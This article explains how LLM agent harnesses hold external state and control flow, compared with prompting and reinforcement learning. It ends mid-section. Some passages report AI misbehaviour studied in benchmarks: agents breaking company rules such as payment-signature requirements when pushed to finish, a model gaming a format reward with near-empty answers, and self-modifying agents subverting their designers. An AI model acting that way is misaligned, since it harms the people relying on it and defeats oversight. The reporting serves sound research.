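# External State and Explicit Control in LLM Agents, Compared with Prompting and Training for Better Reasoning

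## What does it mean to keep an agent's reasoning outside the model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that other software, called the harness, runs repeatedly so that it can use tools and pursue a task over many steps. The harness, which papers also call the scaffold, runtime or orchestration layer, builds the model's prompts, runs the tools, stores data and decides when to call the model again. Keeping an agent's reasoning outside the model means that the harness holds the plans, notes and partial results that the work produces, and often decides the order of the steps. Only the written products of reasoning can move to the harness, while the computation that produces them stays in the model.

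*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) introduces its review of the field with the example of a coding agent. A user asks the agent to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a formal proposal that the project accept the change.

### A single call to the model

The harness sends a prompt, which software converts into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones, P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). It samples one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the response is complete. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can handle. Context windows have become large. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, for OpenAI's model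 of September 2026.

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls language models "stateless". If the coding agent opened a configuration file three calls ago, the model can use its contents now only because the harness has put them in the prompt again. So every agent depends on some storage outside the model. The form of that storage varies between designs, and the simplest is one long transcript.

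Within a single call, a model uses its own output as scratch space. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and each written step becomes input for the next. Reasoning models, which are trained to do this unprompted, can write at great length, and all of that text takes up room in the context window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 wrote up to 96,000 tokens on one competition mathematics problem.

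### The agent loop

A model that only writes a chain of thought cannot look anything up or run a test. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines chain of thought with actions. In its notation, the context at step t is everything so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An element of L, called a "thought", is added to the context for the model to read at the next step, but it has no effect on the environment and returns no observation. The model repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation, and the context grows with every round.

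The original ReAct experiments used Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish. ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below plain chain of thought at 29.4%, but it did better at checking factual claims, with 60.9% against 56.3%. In 200 HotpotQA runs reviewed by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's, while reasoning errors accounted for 16% of chain of thought's failures and 47% of ReAct's. A common error in ReAct was to keep repeating earlier thoughts and actions. In a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

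The reason ReAct worked is less certain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts on tasks such as the household game and traced the gains to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems. The study detected no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions, and even trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why models plan better, but a weaker one to the loop as software, since current agents run it without such examples.

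*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a commercial version, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The first prompt contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions, any instructions the user has saved, the current directory and finally the request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. For the example job, the model might read the neighbouring code, edit a file, run the tests, get a failure and edit again. The loop ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool call, so the model determines when the work is finished.

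Because each request repeats everything before it, the total text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching brings computation back to roughly linear growth, but only while the old prompt remains an exact prefix of the new one. This makes it cheaper to append to the transcript than to change earlier parts, but the transcript cannot grow forever. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* cites an average of 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem for one coding model on a set of software repair tasks. Codex handles long transcripts by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length.

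### What a long history does to the work

Another problem, besides running out of room, is context rot, the loss of quality as the prompt grows. The term became popular with *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber at the company Chroma. They tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks, such as finding one sentence in a long text or copying out a series of repeated words, and changed only the length of the input while keeping the difficulty fixed. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence that answered it or when the text contained wrong answers that resembled the right one.

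Chroma develops retrieval software, so it has an interest in short prompts, and the models it tested (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and others of that time) are now old. Models have since become much better at finding information in long inputs. One current test asks a model to pick out a particular earlier request among many similar ones. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, reports OpenAI's results. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

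Working well for a hundred steps is harder than finding a passage, though. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading open-weight models on web and document searches. As the transcripts grew, the models increasingly gave up, or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt, long before they had filled their context windows. They did this even on questions they answered correctly in most other runs. At a given transcript length, these endings were generally more common in runs with more failed attempts, so the content of the history seems to matter as well as its length. The study left out closed models because their makers encrypt the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a model like GPT-6 Astra behaves the same way.

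There is also evidence against blaming length at all. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H, so at 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks and found roughly this decay. When the models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at four links and 13% of the time at sixteen. In the other tasks, replacing the full history with a carried-over state and a window of recent turns made the decline steeper. The models are old or small and the tasks artificial, so the result may not transfer to present coding agents, but it does count against the idea that a shorter prompt is automatically better. Shortening the prompt can remove the agent's own earlier work, so the choice of what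 to store and show matters more than the token count.

### Weights, prompt and harness

Someone who wants the coding agent to do better can intervene in three places.

The first is the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They would hold general skills, such as knowledge of the programming language, a sense of what a good test looks like, and perhaps a habit of running the tests after each edit. These skills are available in every task without taking up prompt space. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, changing a single fact means retraining or editing the model, which can have side effects elsewhere, and nobody can inspect the weights to see which rule the agent followed.

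The prompt would hold the details specific to this job, such as the repository's naming conventions, an example of an acceptable pull request, and the sentence "run the full test suite before you open a pull request". Anyone can edit the prompt in a minute. But the model has to attend to everything else in the context as well, and it may not follow the instruction.

The same requirement can be written as a program in the harness. The program can run the tests itself after every edit, write the results to a file, and withhold the tool that opens pull requests until the tests pass. It can also keep a plan on disk that survives a crash or a compaction. But somebody has to write and maintain the code, and a rule that suits one repository may obstruct work in another.

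Xia and colleagues tried to stop models from giving up too early by making changes in two of these places, the prompt and the harness. On a benchmark of hard web searches, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs ended with the model giving up or giving a doubtful wrong answer. Prompting the model to keep searching reduced this to 53.0%. Having the harness trigger a summary whenever the history passed a set length reduced it to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 35.0% to 46.6%. Much of this benefit came from getting the model to do more work, as the average number of tool calls rose from about 22 to 58. With the summaries, 38% of runs also hit the turn limit without producing an answer.

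Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, represent an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of a model and a harness. Published scores increasingly name both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the model's coding score of 67 as its score "in Codex", next to rivals' scores in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes a 1.9-fold gain in the speed of web tasks to the new model combined with an updated harness, without saying how much each contributed. The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. Guo and colleagues describe a recent phase in which developers train into the weights the planning, tool use and error recovery that earlier systems supplied from outside.

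### Where the work lives and who chooses the next step

External state and explicit control are separate ideas, though discussions of harnesses often conflate them. External state means keeping plans, notes and results in files, variables or databases that outlast the model's context. Explicit control means that a program, rather than the model, picks the next step. A design can have either one without the other, and Guo and colleagues list the state store and the control loop as separate components of their six-part harness.

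ReAct in its basic form has neither external state nor explicit control. A self-critique chain, one of the prompting methods that Sumers and colleagues analyse, has only explicit control. A program calls the model in a fixed order for an answer, a critique and a better answer, all of which accumulate in the prompt. InfiAgent, described by Zhou and colleagues, has only external state. It saves plans, intermediate variables and tool outputs to files, and at each step the model reads a snapshot of the workspace and a few recent actions, then chooses what to do. Tree of Thoughts has both. A search program keeps a tree of partial solutions, prompts the model to propose and rate continuations, and selects which branch to extend.

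| | The model chooses the next step | A program chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| **Work stays in the prompt** | ReAct: one growing transcript | Self-critique chain: answer, critique, new answer |
| **Work lives outside the prompt** | InfiAgent: files hold the state of the task | Tree of Thoughts: a search program holds the tree |

The coding agent could fall into any of the four cells. If it has only a transcript, it rereads old test output to work out what remains. A fixed chain would make it write, review and revise in that order, even if the review found nothing. A task file would let it stop one day and resume the next, though it might still skip the tests. A search program would have it draft several versions of the feature and discard the ones that rated badly.

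Real systems mix these approaches. Codex leaves its choices to the model, but the code it edits is state on disk. Even the ReAct experiments used some explicit control. Yao and colleagues capped the HotpotQA runs at seven steps, and their best scores on both question sets came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over many chains of thought. One version switched from ReAct to the vote when ReAct ran out of steps, and the other switched from the vote to ReAct when no answer won half the votes.

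External state can be unreadable to people. The compacted history in Codex includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The item is stored outside the model and helps the model on the next call, but a person reviewing the run can't read it.

### Older versions of the idea

The separation of stored state from control is much older than language models. Sumers and colleagues trace it to production systems, which the logician Emil Post proposed in 1943. A production is a rule for rewriting a string. For example, XYZ → XWZ means that Y may become W when it is between X and Z. A set of these rules determines which strings can be reached from a starting string, but not which rule to apply next. Ranking the rules by priority turns them into an algorithm. Three rules in a fixed order can divide a row of strokes by five and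 leave the remainder.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon applied the scheme to human problem solving, replacing strings with conditions about the world. In their thermostat example, if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the rule is to turn the furnace on. Cognitive architectures then added memory and a decision procedure to large collections of rules. Soar, the standard example, has a working memory for the current situation and long-term stores for rules, facts and past episodes. In each cycle it checks its rules against working memory, proposes and ranks possible actions, and carries out the best. Such systems became less popular in AI because they needed many hand-written rules and were limited to domains that logical predicates could describe.

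A language model eases both difficulties. Sumers and colleagues treat it as a probabilistic production system that, given a string X, assigns a probability to each continuation Y and rewrites X as XY. If the analogy holds, the control methods once used to organise productions might also organise model calls. Their framework, CoALA, describes any language agent by its memory, its action space and its decision procedure. Working memory is a data structure that persists between calls, and each prompt draws on part of it. For the coding agent, it would hold the plan and the latest test result. Episodic memory would hold logs of earlier runs, semantic memory would hold facts about the repository, and procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. External actions include running a command. Internal actions are retrieving from long-term memory, reasoning over working memory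 and writing to long-term memory. The decision procedure proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. CoALA provides a vocabulary for comparing designs but does not measure which works better. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is riskier than letting it store facts, because a change can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

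Zhou and colleagues call this "externalization". In their account, memory takes over continuity, written skills take over know-how, and protocols (fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents) take over coordination, while the harness makes the three work together. They borrow their explanation from Donald Norman, who used the term "cognitive artifact" for a device that maintains, displays or operates on information. A shopping list, for example, replaces the task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of reading it, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, a task file lets the coding agent read which tests have passed instead of reconstructing this from a hundred turns of transcript.

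The review goes further and claims that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model rather than to it. Only comparisons that hold the model fixed can settle this, so Norman's account cannot. His account does help predict failures, since an artifact helps only while it represents the task correctly. Zhou and colleagues list these failures: stale records, summaries that have lost a needed detail, stores so full that the relevant item is hard to find, and false entries. For example, if the task file still marks the tests as passing after a later edit has broken them, the agent may rely on the file and open its pull request.

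## How far do prompting and training improve reasoning on their own?

Prompting and training have improved models' reasoning a great deal without plan files or search programs. In 2022, a change of prompt could triple a model's score on school mathematics. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length without such prompts. The best of these models now solve research calculations in an ordinary agent loop, so a more elaborate harness is useful only if it improves on that.

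### Prompts that ask for the steps

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put eight example problems in the prompt before a new problem, each with its reasoning written out before the answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, PaLM-540B scored 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method needed a new prompt for each new kind of task. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and found that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to raise scores on several kinds of task.

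The usual explanation is that a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little computation before answering if its reply has to begin with the answer.

A single chain can still go wrong by chance. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, samples k chains for the same question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer:

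â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

Taking the most common answer from 40 sampled reasoning chains raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote can succeed even when most chains are wrong. If 40% of them reach the right number and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the right number is still the most common. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, adding samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it works for numbers but not for pull requests.

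### Searching over partial solutions

Voting compares finished answers, so it can't rescue a chain that went wrong at the start. The main test in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the player can reach 24 in three steps: 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step.

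Tree of Thoughts breaks the game into those three steps and puts a search program in charge. At each step the program prompts the model to propose possible next equations. It then prompts the model to rate whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24, keeps the five best candidates and discards the others. GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 hard games with chain of thought, 9% with a majority vote over 100 chains and 74% with this search. Part of the gain came from having more attempts. If any one of the 100 chains counted as a success, chain of thought reached 49%. (Whether structure beats the same model given an equal token budget is a separate question.)

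Tree of Thoughts needs a search program because no prompt contains the tree, though people often classify it as a prompting method. Even self-consistency needs a small program to launch the samples and count the votes. So two of the three classic prompting methods for improving reasoning already moved some of the control outside the model.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning made it possible to get long chains of reasoning without prompting for them. Developers start with a trained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known numerical answers or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, say sixteen. A program then rewards each attempt based only on its final answer, with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

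In one common method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, the training software then compares each attempt with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If four of sixteen attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, with a limit on the size of each change. It repeats this over many thousands of problems. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

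This training grades only the final answer, so it reinforces any habit that tends to make that answer right, including checking a result, abandoning a failed approach and writing more. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model, trained this way without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a competition mathematics exam. Such a model can try an idea, reject it and go back within its chain of thought, which is some of what Tree of Thoughts needed a program to do.

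The training also helps agents. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 31B in Claude Code with its reasoning mode on and off. On a set of data analysis tasks, the average run took 108.8 turns without reasoning and 18.0 with it. Much of the difference came from the model getting stuck without reasoning. It tried to edit files 2,757 times and kept retrying, though 95.4% of the attempts failed. Both versions ran in the same harness, so the improvement came from the model, though fewer turns don't necessarily mean more tasks solved. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) also reports rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on it, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%. Harnesses improved over those years too, so the gain didn't come from the models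 alone.

Training of this kind improves only what the checker measures. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a public dataset that rewards following simple rules about wording and format. The reward reached its maximum while the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some responses contained little more than the required words. When the reward also covered the requested content, the same model did not collapse this way. Its score on the matching benchmark rose from 0.42 to 0.82, but it gained less than one point on two outside instruction-following benchmarks.

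### What a step-by-step prompt still adds

Telling models to write out their reasoning should help less once they do it anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with three small models. Mathstral, which is specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% when given only the problem, 86.1% with "Let's think step by step" and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, but the examples lowered its score less. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training in reasoning, still gained 14 points from the step-by-step sentence. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that worked examples distract a capable model because it has to imitate their style and format as well as solve the problem.

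These are small models of an earlier generation. In their 2025 report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested models with built-in reasoning on graduate-level science questions. Asking the models to think step by step raised the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about three percentage points and lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about as much. It also made responses slower.

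Such figures need care because the measured benefit of step-by-step prompting can depend on how the direct answers used for comparison are obtained. In a larger study, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on 398 competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode off. They obtained direct answers in two ways, either by asking for the answer alone or by writing the start of the answer themselves and cutting the model off after 16 tokens. Step-by-step prompting scored 2.7 points higher than the first method and 16.0 points higher than the second. When asked for only the answer, the model still wrote at length on 79% of the questions.

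So writing out steps still helped Qwen4-Max, but prompting it to do so had become almost unnecessary. This result does not directly show how prompts affect a model in reasoning mode, and Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer turn that mode off in three leading developers' flagship models.

The effect also varies by task. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that at one difficulty level of a test of spatial reasoning from text, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most of the open-weight models scored lower with the prompt, partly because the extra reasoning left too little space for an answer in the required data format. Mistral-7B produced valid output 70.4% of the time without the prompt and 7.3% with it.

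### Research calculations in an ordinary harness

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results for models with little added structure. It uses 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem starts from a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, write a program to solve them near points where they become singular, and extract one number.

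GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web search, it solved 46. Chandra and colleagues used the standard commercial harness and gave no hints. They initially marked several more answers wrong, but when they checked with the contributors, they found errors in the human solutions.

The harness still mattered because it let the model run programs and read their output. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also running in Codex with web search, solved only 27 problems. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and the open-weight GLM 5.3 solved 21. The differences within each harness must come mainly from the models, although OpenAI and Anthropic may have tuned their harnesses to suit their own models.

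Each agent had only one run at each problem, so small differences in score mean little. The problems also suit this kind of model, because each has a definite answer that someone already knew how to reach. Chandra and colleagues say that agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions or changing direction when a problem proves too hard. On these well-defined calculations, however, an elaborate search program could have solved only one more problem.

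### Obeying a long list of rules

Models have improved less at following every instruction they receive. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as including a particular word, avoiding another or ending with an exact sentence. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed all their rules.

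| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this decline occurs because small failure rates compound, as they do in long tasks. If the rules are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's result with ten rules implies that it obeys each one about 99.4% of the time, so it should obey all forty 77% of the time. It did so only 24% of the time, so it also became worse at each rule as the list grew. Eliav did not test the strongest current models, and few people need an essay that obeys eighty rules about wording. Earlier tests found a similar decline. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the best of 20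 models included only 68% of 500 required words in a business report.

How constraints are arranged makes a large difference to how well models follow them. Goldstein and colleagues asked models to draft documents under as many as 80 constraints. GPT-5.5 achieved a weighted score of 96% when each constraint applied to one section, but 71% when a smaller number applied to the whole document, where no model exceeded 85%. The two kinds of task are not strictly comparable, and part of the work was judged by another language model that agreed only moderately with human graders. Still, the result fits the advice in *AGENTIF* (2025) to split long instructions into subtasks. The instructions in that study came from real agent applications and averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints.

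Instructions can also conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) identifies growing tension between instructions as an important reason for the decline. Adding a repair step after the model had written its response raised compliance by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

Coding agents have the same trouble with the rules of real projects. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contribution guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatic checks and had agents fix 500 bugs and prepare pull requests. Agents given a link to the guidelines and told to read them first tried to open them in only 28.9% of runs. Putting all the rules in one local file largely solved that problem, but the best combination of model and harness still reached only 71.2% compliance, though it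 produced working code for 93.8% of the bugs. About half the violations in successful runs happened during the work, such as committing a change without first running the test suite, so a reviewer who saw only the final code would have missed them. Many of the checks only approximate the written rule, and the models were mostly cheaper ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### A high rate of compliance and a guarantee

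An agent may read a rule, understand it and break it anyway. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as by making a payment that lacked a second signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request and in 32.2% when the same rule was in a company document. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the models were told to keep going until the task was finished and were automatically reminded whenever they stopped. Under that pressure, in 98.3% of the violations where the rule was in a document, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool.

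Under the same pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7%. Better training may therefore remove most violations. But even at 1% per run, the chance of at least one violation in 500 runs is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, if runs are independent. Developers also can't assume that a rate measured in one setting will hold in another, since a few sentences urging the agent to finish raised the average violation rate.

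A guarantee has to cover every run, including those unlike anything in the evaluation. If the harness withholds the pull-request tool until the tests pass, the coding agent can't use that tool early, whatever the model writes. The rule holds for weak and strong models alike, as long as the harness checks the right thing and the agent has no other way to open a pull request.

### What happens to the reasoning afterwards

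Better reasoning also doesn't leave results that later work can easily use. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent's reasoning tokens stay in the context only until it completes the current request. Suppose the coding agent works out in its chain of thought that three other modules depend on the function it is about to change, and uses this to make a correct edit. When someone asks for a related change a week later, the agent has to work out those dependencies again.

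Saving the full text helps only a little. The conclusion about the three modules is then one sentence in a long transcript, without an identifier that another program could use to request it. It isn't linked to the files the agent had read, so it isn't flagged as out of date when one of them changes. The text also may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In Tree of Thoughts, by contrast, the program can return to any partial solution it has kept, but only until the search ends.

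## What changes when a program chooses the next step?

When a program chooses the next step, the steps written into it run in the same order every time, and each call to the model can have a shorter prompt. But somebody has to know the steps in advance, and so far there is only weak experimental evidence that agents controlled this way complete more tasks.

Control flow is the order in which steps run, including loops, branches, retries and stopping. In the agent loop, the model determines the control flow one turn at a time. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that the model shouldn't have this job. They would use a program to repeat a step exactly eight times, since that has one correct outcome, which any programming language can produce. They would call the model only for work such as summarising a page, which needs judgement and has many acceptable outcomes.

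### Eight pages and a report

Qi and colleagues give the example of fetching eight web pages, summarising each one and writing a report. When the model chooses each step, this runs as an ordinary agent loop with a tool that fetches pages. Once page 1 is in the transcript, the model has to infer how far it has got and choose whether to summarise page 1, fetch page 2 or start the report. It faces a similar choice after every page, and each choice is a sample from a probability distribution. Qi and colleagues illustrate three possible failures, in which the model fetches page 1 again, leaves out page 5 or stops too early.

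Written as code, the task looks like this:

```
summaries = []
for url in urls:
    page = fetch(url)
    summaries.append(summarise(page))
report = write_report(summaries)
```

The functions `summarise` and `write_report` each call the model, and the rest is ordinary code. The program makes nine calls, one for each page and one for the report. When the model summarises page 5, it reads only page 5, and its output can't make the program skip page 6.

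Qi and colleagues do not measure how often a model gets this task wrong. A strong current model would probably make few mistakes with eight pages. The loop matters more when there are eight thousand pages, because small error rates compound, or when skipping one page would have serious consequences.

The loop ensures that the program requests a summary of every page, but the summary can still be wrong. If a site returns an error message, for example, the model may summarise that message. In *agents need control flow, not more prompts*, the blogger brian regards capitalised instructions such as "DO NOT SKIP" as a sign that prompting has reached its limit. But he also warns that control flow without error checks is "just a fast way to reach the wrong conclusion". Without such checks, someone has to watch the run, inspect all the results afterwards or trust them. For the eight pages, a program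 could check that each page loaded and that each summary contains text, but checking that a summary is accurate is much harder.

### Pipelines, state machines, graphs and functions

A fixed pipeline, the simplest form of explicit control, runs a list of stages in order and never goes back. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds one pure example, Agentless, which consists of ten scripts that pass their results through files. The scripts locate the code that a bug report concerns, have the model write 20 candidate patches independently, and choose one by majority vote. If the early stages locate the wrong code, no later stage can send the work back. Even so, Rombaut notes that Agentless's developers showed it could match or beat more autonomous agents on a set of real software repairs.

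A state machine has a set of states and rules for moving between them, including back to earlier states. The rules can depend on what has happened so far. In Prometheus, another coding agent in Rombaut's study, the program chooses the next state based on whether the agent has reproduced the bug. Within each state, the model chooses its own tools.

Salesforce, the business software company, sells a version of this approach. Developers write an agent's behaviour in Agent Script, a language that mixes program logic with instructions for the model. A compiler turns the script into a graph, which a state machine runs. Steps without instructions for the model run as ordinary code. The model usually still decides which part of the script handles a user's request, and it writes the replies.

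In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the script asks for the two accounts and the amount until all three are valid, then compares the amount with a fixed limit. It sets a variable called `validation_passed` to true only after these checks pass. Until then, the list of tools that the model receives does not include the transfer tool. If the amount is too high, the model explains the customer's options but cannot make the transfer. Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set this variable, since the model would then decide whether the check had passed.

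A dependency graph shows which steps must wait for others. A step is ready when everything it depends on has finished, so several steps can be ready at once. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) describes the agent loop as a scheduler that never has more than one step ready. In its example, an agent fixes a bug by searching two modules, reading both, finding the cause, trying two alternative patches, running the tests, updating the documentation and writing a report. This takes 11 turns one step at a time, but six rounds with a graph, because the two searches can run together, as can the two readings. In Wei's design, the plan cannot change while it is running. If a step fails, the program retries it a limited number of times, then attempts a local repair, and only then requests a new version of the plan.

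Wei has not built or tested this system, and the example assumes that the planner finds all the dependencies correctly. The example also runs the two patches at the same time and keeps whichever works first, which the design rules out elsewhere. Many current models can request several tool calls in one turn, so an ordinary agent loop might not need all 11.

Qi and colleagues prefer ordinary code in which some functions call the model. A programmer gives such a function a description, typed inputs and a required form of output, and the rest of the program uses it like any other function. Because functions can call other functions, the structure can grow during the run. The program might prompt the model for the next stage and then branch on its answer, but the model can only choose among branches that exist in the code.

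### What each call has to read

In an agent loop, the model needs the transcript partly to work out where it is in the task. A program already has that information, so it can give the model a shorter prompt. Qi and colleagues propose a rule based on how functions call one another. During a call, the model receives the full context of the call's ancestors (its caller, that function's caller, and so on up to the start), but only a summary of calls that have already finished. Suppose function A calls B, and B calls C and then D. While D is running, the model receives the full context of A and B and one line about C, without C's prompt or intermediate work.

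For example, suppose a task's instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each step produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning and tool output, and a summary of a finished step takes 100. The table compares the length of the prompt at the start of a step, in tokens, for a flat log, which keeps everything, and for two ways of applying the rule. In the first, a single parent function calls all 50 steps. In the second, the parent calls five functions with 1,000 tokens of context each, and each of these calls ten steps.

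| Step | Flat log | One parent, 50 steps | Five groups of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 25 | 49,000 | 3,400 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 99,000 | 5,900 | 3,300 |

Over the whole run, the model receives 2.5 million tokens of earlier material and instructions with the flat log, compared with 172,500 with the single parent. Real agents use fewer tokens than the flat log because they compact long transcripts, but the single parent still uses far fewer than they do.

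Qi and colleagues go further and claim that the length of a prompt depends on the depth of the call rather than on the number of steps. The single-parent column contradicts this. The depth stays the same throughout, yet the prompt grows almost sixfold, because the parent keeps a summary of every finished child. In general, the length is

L = Σᵢ (fᵢ + nᵢs)

where the sum runs over the call's ancestors, fᵢ is the size of an ancestor's own context, nᵢ is the number of its children that have finished, and s is the size of a summary. Depth limits the length only if there is also a limit on the number of children.

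The paper's own example of a code-review agent keeps one summary for each file, so its prompt grows with the number of files. Fzkuji, in *OpenProgram*, the documentation for the software behind the paper, likewise describes a login task in which the last call automatically sees what the two calls before it returned. (Fzkuji is the GitHub name of Zichuan Fu, one of the paper's two lead authors.)

Grouping the steps into nested functions slows the growth of the prompt. If each function has at most ten children, a thousand steps need only three levels of functions above them, and the longest prompt is 5,700 tokens under the same assumptions. It would be 100,900 tokens if all the steps shared a single parent, and almost 2 million with a flat log.

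Qi and colleagues object that shortening a transcript destroys information, such as an early guess about the cause of a bug. But their own rule can also remove information from what the model sees. If C notices something odd and leaves it out of its one-line summary, D will not see it. The harness keeps the full record, so a person can find the missing detail later, and a programmer could write a step that looks it up. Grouping makes the problem worse because one summary then has to cover ten steps.

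### The OSWorld results
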